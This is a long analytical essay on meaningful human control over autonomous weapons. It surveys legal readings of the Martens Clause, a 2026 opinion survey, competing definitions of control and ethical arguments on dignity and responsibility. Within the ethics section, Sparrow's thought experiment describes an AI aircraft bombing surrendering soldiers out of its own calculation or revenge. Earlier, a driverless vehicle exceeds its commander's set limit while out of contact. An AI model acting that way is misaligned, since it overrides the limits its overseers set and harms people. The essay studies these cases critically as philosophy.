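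In 2009 the ICRC published guidance on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. No explicit rule required soldiers to capture such people instead of killing them, but the ICRC derived a duty to use the least harmful means from the principles of humanity and military necessity. This is something of a precedent for deriving duties from general principles, though not an encouraging one, because important states and commentators largely rejected the result.

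On the more modest reading, the Martens Clause serves as a reminder to states that people remain protected where no specific rule exists, and it helps lawyers interpret unclear rules. It does not prohibit a weapon by itself. Supporters of this reading can also deny that there is a gap in the law, since distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to autonomous weapons. The International Court of Justice observed in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that no rule makes a weapon's legality depend on specific authorisation.

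Scholars disagree about the clause. Shany and Shereshevsky cite Theodor Meron, who gives it a central role in making the laws of war more humane, and Antonio Cassese, who found its implications ambiguous. They also explain why advocates of more human control should be wary of relying on it. States may ignore duties they never agreed to. And if lawyers can derive new duties from humanity, military lawyers can use the same method to derive new permissions from necessity, such as permission to attack a militant group's financial assets or to refuse consent to relief operations.

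Shany and Shereshevsky would therefore prefer a specific new rule. Failing that, they see a firmer basis in human rights law. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, said that states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement "unless it has been established" that their use conforms with the right to life. Human rights law doesn't settle the matter either, because the laws of war usually take priority when the two conflict on the battlefield.

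The modest reading better fits how states behave. If most governments thought the clause already required human control, they would probably not have spent so long arguing over whether any rule did. Ethics may still influence how a court understands a word like "excessive", but the clause is a weak basis for telling a commander that an otherwise lawful attack is forbidden.

### What the public thinks

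The ambitious reading also requires knowing what public conscience dictates, and the clause gives no method for finding out. Opinion polls are one possible source of evidence.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. The polling company Ipsos ran it online between January and March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). They also rated their agreement with several statements about autonomous weapons from 1 to 7.

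The first column below concerns an autonomous defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. The second concerns AI that only identifies potential targets for future air strikes. The third shows agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | Autonomous defence system | AI identifies targets | Never without human control |
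|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 4.67 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 4.92 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 4.93 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.31 | 4.85 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.42 | 5.03 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 5.04 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 4.87 | 5.22 | 6.09 |
| China | 4.98 | 5.41 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.38 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. In the other countries, the average respondent leaned slightly towards calling it appropriate, while agreeing, often strongly, that machines should never decide about life and death without human control.

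Some respondents may hold a principle but not apply it consistently. Others may see no conflict because they think the people who set up and switch on a defence system are controlling it. The wording probably also mattered, since "defence" sounds reassuring and "enemy units" could mean tanks or people. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive system would have met more principled opposition.

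General attitudes to AI also helped to predict the answers. With other factors held constant, respondents one standard deviation more opposed to lethal autonomy in principle rated the autonomous system 0.17 points lower, and those one standard deviation more optimistic about AI's benefits rated it 0.74 points higher. This is awkward if public conscience means a settled moral conviction, because the answers vary with opinions about, for example, AI and the economy.

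The averages may also overstate support, because people who gave no rating tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy. The share who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. Comparisons between countries are only approximate, because people in different places may use the scale differently. The survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia, Israel, India, or any country in Africa or Latin America.

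As evidence about public conscience, the survey supports keeping humans in control of lethal decisions, but it gives much less support to any particular kind of control. Governments could cite the third column to argue that a person should approve every target, or the first to argue that activating the system is enough.

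## Proposed definitions of meaningful human control, from loose to strict

Lawyers, philosophers, roboticists and military researchers have defined meaningful human control in several ways. According to Just Security, advocates see it as the minimum requirement for regulating autonomous weapons, but some of the definitions describe something closer to an ideal.

### An informed decision

Horowitz and Scharre began with the weapons that armed forces already use. They looked at how people control them in ground, air and naval combat, and picked out what the cases had in common. On this basis they proposed three "essential components" of meaningful human control:

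1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to make sure that their action is lawful.
3. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, give them effective control over its use.

CNAS (2015), the think tank that published their paper, presented the same components to the CCW that April as a description of control in today's weapons. It aimed to help delegates see what future weapons might lack.

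The definition turns a description of current practice into a minimum. Governments can easily accept it because they would not have to give up weapons they regard as normal. But it would be hard to use the definition to show that people have too little control over a weapon already in common use, because such weapons set the standard.

Horowitz and Scharre's definition also sets a low minimum. Its second component adds little to existing law, since it requires only enough information to act lawfully. Nobody has to watch the weapon after launch or be able to call it back. They leave open whether someone must control each attack or whether a senior commander could just set the rules of engagement. In the second case, one decision at headquarters could count as control over months of attacks. They describe their paper as a step in a continuing discussion.

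### Control over each attack

The NGO that coined the phrase wanted to rule out control at such a distance. In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Article 36 (2016) listed four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users
- accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time
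- accountability "to a certain standard".

Article 36's 2013 version covered only information, action and accountability. The new element about technology includes a requirement that weapons fail safely. The potential to intervene is also new, though it seems to be compulsory only for some weapons. Article 36 says it "may be necessary" for a system that operates for a long time, because the commander's information goes out of date.

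On this view, a human must make a new legal judgement before a machine moves from one attack to the next. Since one attack can include several strikes, the organisation worries that armed forces with autonomous weapons will be tempted to define "attack" more broadly. For example, a commander who now assesses a strike on one fuel depot might one day treat destroying every enemy vehicle in a province as a single attack. The operation could look acceptable as a whole but include strikes that would be unlawful by themselves.

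Article 36 explicitly offers its definition as a minimum, and uses "meaningful" to express a threshold. Each element has to be present to a sufficient degree, but the organisation leaves states to work out what degree is sufficient.

The elements seem even more flexible in a companion paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, where Roff and Moyes describe them as features that enhance control. This suggests a scale rather than a cut-off. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the context, and another system can intervene instead of a person. Roff and Moyes expect that deciding how much control is enough will be a political choice.

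Article 36 names four elements of a minimum standard but doesn't specify how much of each is required. The organisation left this open deliberately because it wanted to structure the debate, not end it. But two governments could endorse all four elements and still disagree about whether a munition that searches for tanks for ten hours meets the standard.

### Responding to reasons

In a 2018 paper on autonomous systems in general, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven instead drew on a theory of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who developed the theory, hold that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for controlling a machine.

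The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that what the system does be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, and to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

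Neither condition specifies whether the human must be in, on or out of the loop. A weapon could attack by itself for hours and still be under control if it held its fire whenever its commander would have had good reason to. An operator could also approve every shot without the system being under control, if nobody involved understood how it chose its targets.

The tracking condition is hard for a machine to meet, though it may sound permissive. Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy tanks but spare any crew that surrenders. A munition that reacts only to a tank's heat and shape will treat a surrendering crew like any other, so it fails to track one of the commander's reasons.

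Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present both conditions, tracking and tracing, as necessary, and therefore as a minimum. However, no soldier responds to every relevant moral reason, so perfect tracking would be an ideal rather than a minimum. If imperfect tracking is enough, somebody has to decide how much tracking is required, because the condition doesn't specify it. Tracing would be easier to turn into a rule, because an army can name a responsible person and check what training they had.

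### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing control as the aim with "mission command", an idea from military doctrine. Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve, within what limits and at what risk, and lets them decide how. The paper would treat capable machines as such subordinates. It argues that close control gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful and relies on radio links that an enemy can jam.

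Hepworth and colleagues' main illustration is a fictional driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to give notice and a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, and the vehicle takes it even though its message to the commander fails to get through. The commander approves the detour afterwards, and they treat the episode as a success for mission command.

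That seems reasonable for an ambulance, but an armed vehicle's limits would have to hold even without a radio link. If the vehicle exceeded its limits while out of contact, it might kill people outside them before anyone could approve it.

The proposal describes how a well-run force of humans and machines would operate, so it is closer to an ideal of military organisation than to a minimum standard for human involvement. Although it is meant to replace human control, one of its three main design requirements is more autonomy, because a simple robot cannot interpret a commander's intentions. The other two are responsible design and good communication, and none of the three specifies an attack that would be forbidden.

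Hepworth and colleagues also define control more strictly than some supporters of meaningful human control do, as direct oversight and the ability to intervene. But a commander who understands a weapon, sets its limits and consciously decides to launch it could already meet Horowitz and Scharre's definition. Replacing the word "control" therefore makes less difference than it seems to, at least compared with the loosest definition.

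### An ideal presented as a minimum

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an expert group that campaigns against autonomous weapons and has no connection to the Red Cross, proposed a much stricter definition. At the CCW's first meeting on the subject, ICRAC (2014) listed three "minimum necessary conditions":

1. A commander or operator has "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and can notice and respond to changes since the planning of the attack.
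2. That person takes an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate about the target, the need for the attack and its likely and possible side effects.
3. There is a way to suspend or abort the attack rapidly.

Horowitz and Scharre object that ICRAC's minimum would outlaw many ordinary weapons. ICRAC's own statement allowed for some of them, saying that systems such as Phalanx "may be acceptable" when used defensively against military objects. It reasoned that they repeat a small set of programmed actions in predictable surroundings, with little risk to civilians and under constant human monitoring. These are good reasons to accept them, but the crew still has no time to deliberate about each incoming missile, so allowing them is an exception to ICRAC's minimum.

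Four years later the group's chair, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, presented a scale. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguished five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto the attack.
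5. A program selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

Sharkey considers Levels 3 to 5 unacceptable, and Level 2 potentially acceptable if the person really deliberates. The argument draws on psychology: when people think quickly and automatically, they tend to suppress doubt and ignore missing evidence. For example, an operator who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter without looking around and seeing that a wolf is attacking the man's goats.

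Sharkey calls Level 1 "the ideal". It includes full awareness of the target area, active participation, time to deliberate and a means of aborting the attack. Yet the paper ends by listing these same features as "necessary conditions" for meaningful human control. This is the clearest case of an ideal presented as a minimum, and it implies that anything less is forbidden.

On a more charitable reading, Level 1 may be ideal only because it is most likely to meet the conditions, and a person choosing from a list could also meet them, given enough time. This would explain why Level 2 might be acceptable. But it doesn't explain the word "full", since no commander knows everything about a target area, and "sufficient" would be a more natural word for a minimum requirement.

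In a 2019 statement to the CCW, ICRAC described a version of the same conditions as a possible "good starting point for discussions". The change of label matters in a negotiation because a delegate who rejects an impossible minimum may appear to reject any minimum, and campaigners who have called their ideal the minimum have no lower standard to propose.

### One standard or several

The main objection to a single standard is that weapons and circumstances differ too much, an argument the United States has pressed in Geneva. A rule strict enough for a weapon that selects people may be too strict for a ship's missile defences.

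Two Italian scholars who belong to ICRAC, the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, accept this objection. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, find a flaw in each of three uniform policies:

- Under "boxed autonomy", people set the target parameters, area and time limit in advance. This can suit planned strikes on known objectives, but civilians may enter the box after the weapon has started searching.
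- "Denied autonomy" never lets a machine select and engage targets, so it would ban air defences that few people object to.
- "Supervised autonomy" keeps a person on the loop, but as weapons get faster the supervision may become a formality.

ICRAC defended a general standard in its 2019 statement. It considered "human in the loop" too simple, but thought a detailed account of how people control every weapon in every context would be "far too complex".

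*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) proposes an alternative in which the right level of control depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Even a simplified version has eight yes-or-no questions: whether the weapon is purely defensive, whether people knew about the target in advance, whether the target is a person or an occupied vehicle, whether civilians are nearby, whether hostile autonomous systems are nearby, whether the weapon loiters, whether it uses machine learning, and whether it operates in a swarm. This complexity is a concern because eight such questions have 256 possible combinations of answers, and states would never agree on a rule for each.

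By default, the model requires control at Level 1 or 2 for every weapon unless states have agreed on an exception. Negotiators therefore need to write rules only for the combinations in which they agree that less control is enough, which is a good answer to the worry about complexity.

The exceptions take an "if-then" form. One might be that if a weapon only shoots down rockets aimed at a base, then a person must supervise it and be able to override it. Under any exception, humans must still prevent malfunctions from harming civilians, ensure that someone is accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives.

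Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest allowing Level 4 only for purely defensive systems, such as Phalanx, Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS. They would allow Level 3 for planned strikes on known objectives and in places without civilians, such as the high seas. They rule out Level 5 unless the area and time are so narrow that people have effectively chosen the targets.

They illustrate that limit with guided missiles. If an operator fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks, and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, the operator has chosen the targets, so this counts as Level 1. But the British Brimstone missile can also search for targets within a "kill box", an area the operator marks out. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for this mode, because the missile, not the operator, picks the target.

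They add that in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version of the missile that let a person select the target, because the autonomous version did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. This shows that even the missile's users had doubts about its autonomous mode there, but it is weaker evidence about using that mode in a tank battle in an empty desert.

Amoroso and Tamburrini intend the default as a legal minimum, higher than the one in existing law. They call it "prudential" because, unless states have agreed that less control is enough, everyone should assume that it isn't. They accept that the default may therefore forbid some attacks that would not have been wrong.

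### The four test cases

The table below shows the results of applying each proposal's wording to the four test cases: air defence (A), a tank-hunting munition that nobody can call back (B), a weapon that selects people by sensor profile (C) and 20-second human approval of each target (D). The proposals' supporters might dispute some of the results.

| Proposal | A: air defence | B: tank-hunting munition | C: people by profile | D: 20-second approval |
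|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepworth and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Article 36 | Passes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes | Unclear | Fails | Unclear |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| ICRAC (2014) | Unclear | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Sharkey | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

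Hepworth and colleagues get "unclear" throughout because they explain how to delegate tasks to machines, but not which attacks a commander may not delegate.

Case A passes under four proposals, for different reasons. Horowitz and Scharre start from normal practice, and Case A is an example of it. Under Article 36's definition, a volley of missiles can count as one attack, which the crew assesses when it switches the system on. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the system responds to the reason that matters most, an incoming missile, and the crew is responsible for the system.

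Amoroso and Tamburrini had to soften Sharkey's scale to allow case A as an exception. Sharkey's Level 4 gives a person "restricted time to veto", whereas theirs gives a person the power to override the machine. A crew facing missiles that arrive within seconds fits both descriptions. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* points out that supervision also requires enough time to intervene, which this crew barely has. The case for the exception must therefore rest mainly on the targets being missiles rather than people.

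Sharkey and ICRAC disagree about case A, even though Sharkey chairs the group. ICRAC's conditions seem to exclude air defences, but ICRAC tolerates them in its 2014 statement. Sharkey calls Level 4 unacceptable, makes no exception for air defences, and uses the Patriot air defence system as an example of what can go wrong.

In case B, whether the attack meets Horowitz and Scharre's definition depends on how much the commander knows. A brief search of a small area that a drone has just checked would probably meet it, but a ten-hour search of a large area probably would not. Area and duration also matter under Article 36's proposal. The strict proposals rule the munition out regardless of these details, ICRAC's because nobody can abort the attack and Amoroso and Tamburrini's because nobody chose the vehicle.

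The looser definitions, from Horowitz and Scharre and from Article 36, have no condition about whether the target is a person. In Case C, a commander could therefore argue that the information was sufficient in an area where only soldiers were present. The tracking condition rules the weapon out more firmly, because a weapon that reacts only to a human shape and a rifle cannot respond to the reasons for sparing a particular person.

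No proposal clearly passes case D, although it is the only case in which a human approves every strike. Under the looser ones, the result depends on what the operator knows beyond what is on the screen. Sharkey classes it as Level 3 and fails it. Amoroso and Tamburrini also fail it by default, but might allow it in a tightly controlled place. Their example is South Korea's Super aEgis II, an armed robotic sentry on the border with North Korea.

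Air defence is the only case in the table that passes any of the definitions. The strict definitions forbid the other three cases, while the looser ones leave the decision to whoever judges what is "sufficient". In wartime, this will usually be the armed force that wants to use the weapon.

### Could the exceptions swallow the default?

Amoroso and Tamburrini's model limits this freedom by requiring states to agree on exceptions. Under the CCW's consensus rule, any state could block a new exception, which would protect the default once it was in force. Before then, however, a state could use the same rule to block the default until the others granted an exception for a weapon it wanted to keep, so the list of exceptions might be long from the start.

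States would also have to decide whether a particular weapon falls under an agreed exception. In their outline of a treaty, Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that each state tell the others which of its weapons it wants to exempt and why it thinks an exception applies. States would then write the exceptions jointly, but each would classify its own weapons, at least at first.

This matters most for the word "defensive", because Level 4 is the only exception that lets a machine fire without prior approval. A government could call an armed drone defensive because it patrols a border or protects a convoy. ICRAC warned in 2014 against expanding the role of systems like Phalanx. In 2020, Amoroso and Tamburrini narrowed their own exception to weapons that target objects and not people. They also applied it to Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles from anti-tank missiles, except in operations among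 many civilians.

The 2020 version allows Level 3 as an exception for missions with poor communications. This is narrower than the earlier exception for all planned strikes, but an enemy can cause these conditions almost anywhere by jamming radios. If the link fails completely, nobody can give the approval that Level 3 requires, and commanders will be tempted to ask for Level 5.

A broad Level 3 exception would keep a human involved in every attack but could weaken the human's role. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves say that approving a machine's suggestions is not an adequate safeguard against automation bias. If most strikes in an air campaign were planned, most of its targets might receive only the kind of approval described in case D.

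The CCW already includes a condition of this kind. Its protocol on incendiary weapons limits where they may be used, forbidding air-delivered incendiary attacks on military objectives located among concentrations of civilians. The protocol is more lenient about ground-launched incendiary weapons, although they cause the same burns. This precedent shows that states can agree on such rules, but also that the exceptions may not reflect differences in harm.

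The best protection is probably to write exceptions for particular models and uses, as Amoroso and Tamburrini recommend, rather than for broad categories such as "defensive systems". States would have to update these exceptions as weapons changed, including after software updates that altered how a weapon chose its targets.

Somebody would also have to check that armies kept to the list. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention a proposal for states to keep records of each engagement and show them to a treaty organisation on request, when there is enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous operation. But that evidence might be hard to gather, because a missile that a person aimed and one that found its own target can leave identical wreckage.

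## Ethical arguments for more human involvement than the law requires

Many people would object to letting an autonomous weapon kill anyone without a human deciding on that death, even if the weapon obeyed the laws of war as reliably as a careful soldier. They usually give one or more of four reasons: such a killing violates the victim's dignity, a machine cannot kill for the right reasons, nobody could fairly be held responsible for what the machine did, and a machine cannot choose to spare someone. These reasons support different amounts of human involvement.

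### Dignity

In August 2017 the ICRC invited independent experts to Geneva to discuss the ethics of autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which grew out of that meeting, describes the central claim about dignity: it matters how people die, and not only whether they do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An enemy soldier is still a person, and nobody may kill a person without regard for the value of that life.
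2. Having that regard means weighing the life, by considering whether this person has to die.
3. A machine cannot weigh a life, because it does not understand what a life is worth.
4. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, no human weighs that person's life either.
5. So killing people with autonomous weapons is wrong, even if the law allows it.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told CCW delegates in 2016 that letting machines decide when to use force reduces people to "mere targets". The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Shany and Shereshevsky quote, argues that nobody can delegate justice to an automated process, because human reasoning is part of what makes a decision just. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* compares the situation to a courtroom, where a defendant can ask a human judge to look beyond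 the letter of the law. The comparison is limited because soldiers rarely have a chance to appeal to the humans who shoot at them.

Earlier campaigns against weapons mostly concerned the injuries that the weapons caused or could cause, and governments banned chemical weapons, blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines for that reason. The dignity argument concerns how the decision to kill is made, so it would still apply to an autonomous weapon that killed painlessly and hit only soldiers.

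Many people seem to share the intuition that autonomous weapons fail to respect human dignity. The ICRC mentions a 2017 survey in which the American public and staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence compared autonomous weapons with human-operated drones that had the same results. A lack of respect for human dignity was one of their main objections to the autonomous weapons, and the two groups were about equally worried about it. This shows that people other than campaigners share the intuition, but not that it is correct.

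The main objection is to the step from premise 2 to the conclusion, because ordinary weapons also kill people whose lives nobody has weighed. An artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't know who is there, and a landmine explodes under whoever steps on it. If killing with shells is compatible with dignity, it is hard to see why killing with a more discriminating autonomous weapon would not be. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, among others, doubts that autonomous weapons threaten dignity in any way that older weapons do not.

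The landmine half of this objection is easier to answer, because a defender of the argument can say that using landmines is wrong too. The US Defense Department's manual says that mines may be regarded as "rudimentary autonomous weapons". The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in a paper also called *Killer Robots*, argues that people who use anti-personnel mines take no responsibility for who gets killed, and so show deep disrespect for individual lives. However, states banned these mines largely because they harm civilians, so the ban is weak evidence that those states accepted the argument about respect.

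Artillery shells are a harder case because the officer who orders the fire doesn't consider each soldier individually. One reply is that the officer still decides to attack a particular group of soldiers in a particular trench at that moment. The ICRC similarly distinguishes choosing a specific target or group from giving a weapon only a description, an area and a period of time.

The reply works, but it lowers the standard. If an officer can have enough regard for forty soldiers in a trench without considering each of them, so can a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against them. The objection then applies only to weapons that search for people nobody had in mind.

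Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, distinguish shells from autonomous weapons in a different way. They argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other humans, so a human gunner may kill them but a machine may not. This would explain the intuition that the two weapons differ morally, but soldiers never negotiate such terms. Someone who doubts that it matters whether a human or a machine selects the target will also doubt that soldiers' consent depends on it.

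The strongest version of the dignity argument would require a person to consider each human target before the weapon fires, with enough time and information to do so properly. Pressing a button after 20 seconds would probably not be enough. Armies that couldn't meet this requirement would have to stop using autonomous weapons against people. Under the weaker version, which permits artillery shells, it would be enough for a commander to have chosen a particular group as the target.

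Neither version gives a reason to protect an incoming missile or an empty lorry, since they have no dignity to violate. But a tank has a crew, so a munition that searches for tanks is not exempt from the argument just because its sensors look for a vehicle.

### Killing for the right reasons

According to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that nobody can codify moral reasoning and that machines cannot act for the right reasons.

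Good decisions in war require moral judgement. If nobody can reduce that judgement to rules, nobody can program a machine to exercise it, and machines will make moral mistakes. Miller (2025), a philosopher who writes about military ethics, similarly argues that programmers have to use physical substitutes for moral ideas. A machine can't recognise an innocent person, but it can detect the colour of a uniform, the shape of a weapon and the distance to the next two-legged figure. Miller contrasts war with chess, in which the board is known and the rules are fixed. In war, what counts as militarily necessary is open to dispute and can change as the fighting goes on.

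This is partly a prediction about technology, and it may turn out to be false. A system that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to write down the rules. Miller replies that learning only makes such a system better at following its substitutes for moral understanding, without giving it any. Miller may be right, but if the substitutes became good enough, the machine would attack the same people as a conscientious soldier would. Anyone who still objected would need a reason that didn't depend on the machine making mistakes.

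The claim about reasons is meant to provide one. James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, who thinks the argument is unsound, explains that it applies even to machines whose moral decisions are just as good as ours. It has three premises:

1. Whoever decides to kill a person must do so for the right reasons.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, the machine makes that decision.
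3. A machine cannot act for moral reasons, because it does not take anything to be a reason.

Purves and his colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopath who follows every rule of war but is unmoved by the value of the lives at stake. They also imagine a racist who joins the army to kill members of a group he hates, but kills only lawful targets. Most of us would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited such people, even if it never broke the law.

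But the unease may be about the soldier's character rather than the killing. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* notes that human soldiers may also act for the wrong reasons. A conscript might shoot an enemy only because he is afraid of his sergeant. If the shot was otherwise justified, we might wish he had thought about justice, but it would be strange to say he wronged the enemy by not doing so. On this view, acting for the right reasons is an ideal for soldiers, and premise 1 wrongly treats it as a duty.

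Premise 2 is even more doubtful. Nobody objects to a bullet because it lacks good reasons for killing. If an autonomous weapon is also a tool rather than an agent, we should judge the people who send it, and their reasons may be excellent. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that the argument incoherently assumes a machine can make genuine decisions but cannot be responsible for them.

The best reply is that the commander's reasons may be too general. The ICRC distinguishes the cause of an attack from its justification. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to a hill that enemy snipers use, and it kills an army cook fetching water there. The cook is a lawful target, and the weapon struck because he matched its description of a soldier. That match would explain the strike without justifying it, because the commander had a reason to attack snipers, not cooks.

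This reply fails to defend premise 2 because it attributes the problem to what the human knew and intended, rather than to the nature of the machine. If the commander had watched the hill all morning and seen only snipers, the reasons would have applied to everyone the weapon was likely to find.

Purves and his colleagues describe their objection as a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that other reasons can outweigh. For example, they accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would in that respect be better than an ordinary mine, even though it would choose its victims without having the right reasons. Their argument is therefore an awkward basis for a flat prohibition.

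If all three premises were true, a human would have to make every decision to kill, though saving others' lives might sometimes outweigh this requirement. If humans can supply the reasons in advance, the argument supports a less demanding requirement, that a commander know enough about the place and the likely targets for those reasons to apply to whoever the weapon attacks. Destroying an unoccupied radar needs a military reason, but not one that could justify a death, so in that case the argument applies only to people who might be nearby.

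### Someone to answer for it

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for fighters. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or wants revenge for other machines that the enemy destroyed. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when the aircraft does it.

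Sparrow's answer is that nobody fairly could. The argument has four premises:

1. It is wrong to wage war with weapons whose killings typically leave nobody who can justly answer for them.
2. The designers cannot justly answer for this attack, because they built the machine to learn and could not predict what it would do.
3. The commander who sent the aircraft cannot justly answer for it either, because the machine made its own choice.
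4. The machine cannot answer for it, because nobody can punish a machine in any meaningful sense.

This is the responsibility gap. Sparrow defends premise 1 partly as a matter of respect, comparing killings for which nobody is responsible to the extermination of vermin. The victims' families are also entitled to know who was responsible and why. A practical reason is that courts can't deter war crimes if they have nobody to convict.

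Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than people often suppose. It concerns machines that form and revise something like their own beliefs and values. Sparrow says that ordinary "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions that other long-range weapons don't already raise. A munition that scans a field for hot engines has no aims of its own, so the argument probably doesn't apply to it.

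In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2015) dispute premise 3 with the example of child soldiers, which Sparrow also uses. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them. The children may not have been fully responsible for the killings they committed, but Kony and his adult lieutenants certainly were. Simpson and Müller compare this with letting a learner driver drive alone. If you give a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it, you are responsible for the result, even if you couldn't predict exactly what they would do.

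They accept that responsibility gaps can exist in other cases. If a ten-year-old commits a murder that the parents could not reasonably have foreseen, perhaps no one is fully responsible. But a commander who uses a machine known to be erratic is less like those parents than like Joseph Kony, who armed children and sent them to war.

This is convincing for erratic machines, but less so for a machine that has worked well for ten years and then bombs a surrendering column. The commander had good grounds for trusting it, so it seems unfair to call them negligent.

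Simpson and Müller respond that not every wrongful death requires someone to blame. Suppose a well-designed and inspected bridge collapses after rain so heavy that it comes only once in 300 years. People may die through nobody's fault, because building a stronger bridge would have been wasteful. Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a system ought to have its "tolerance level". If designers, regulators and commanders have all met the required standard, there may still be deaths for which nobody is to blame. As an illustration, they imagine robots that attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants.

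Accepting civilian deaths as a kind of engineering error may seem outrageous, especially since the civilians never agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller's answer depends on how a policy distributes risk. Their example starts with 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from some hazard, so 40 deaths are expected. The table shows three ways to reduce this number.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
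|---|---|---|
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Remove risk for half and reduce it for the rest | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting risk onto a minority saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it makes one million people five times as likely to die as before, for the benefit of others. Another policy would also distribute risk unequally, but would leave everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller think that sending robots to war would resemble this policy, provided that the robots endangered enemy civilians less than human soldiers would. The side with the robots would keep its own soldiers out of danger, and the other side's civilians would also be safer. The risk to those civilians would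 have to be as low as technology could make it, and governments would have a duty to regulate the weapons to ensure this.

This is a good defence of using machines that sometimes fail, if they are safer. It also narrows the disagreement with Sparrow, who accepts that accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible for what they do. Whether a weapon is acceptable then depends largely on how often it does things nobody could have foreseen.

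Others have tried to close the gap by finding someone to hold responsible. *The Soldier's Share* (Schieman) argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (Schulzke) would distribute responsibility through the military chain of command. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that someone accept responsibility in advance, in exchange for the prestige of a high office.

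The advance agreement would guarantee that there was someone to punish, but that person would be well paid to take the blame without gaining any more control over the weapon. Sparrow anticipated this problem, writing that officers would sometimes be entirely responsible for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). The arrangement might still do some good, because anyone about to sign would have a strong incentive to ask how the weapon worked.

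Miller describes how several people can be responsible together. In one example, a soldier reports a man digging, analysts conclude from drone video that he is burying a bomb, the commander orders a strike, and the operator fires. Each is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. Armies can define these roles in advance so that everyone knows what they will have to answer for. Miller would extend joint responsibility to designers and manufacturers who knew that a weapon was unpredictable, and to politicians who approved it anyway.

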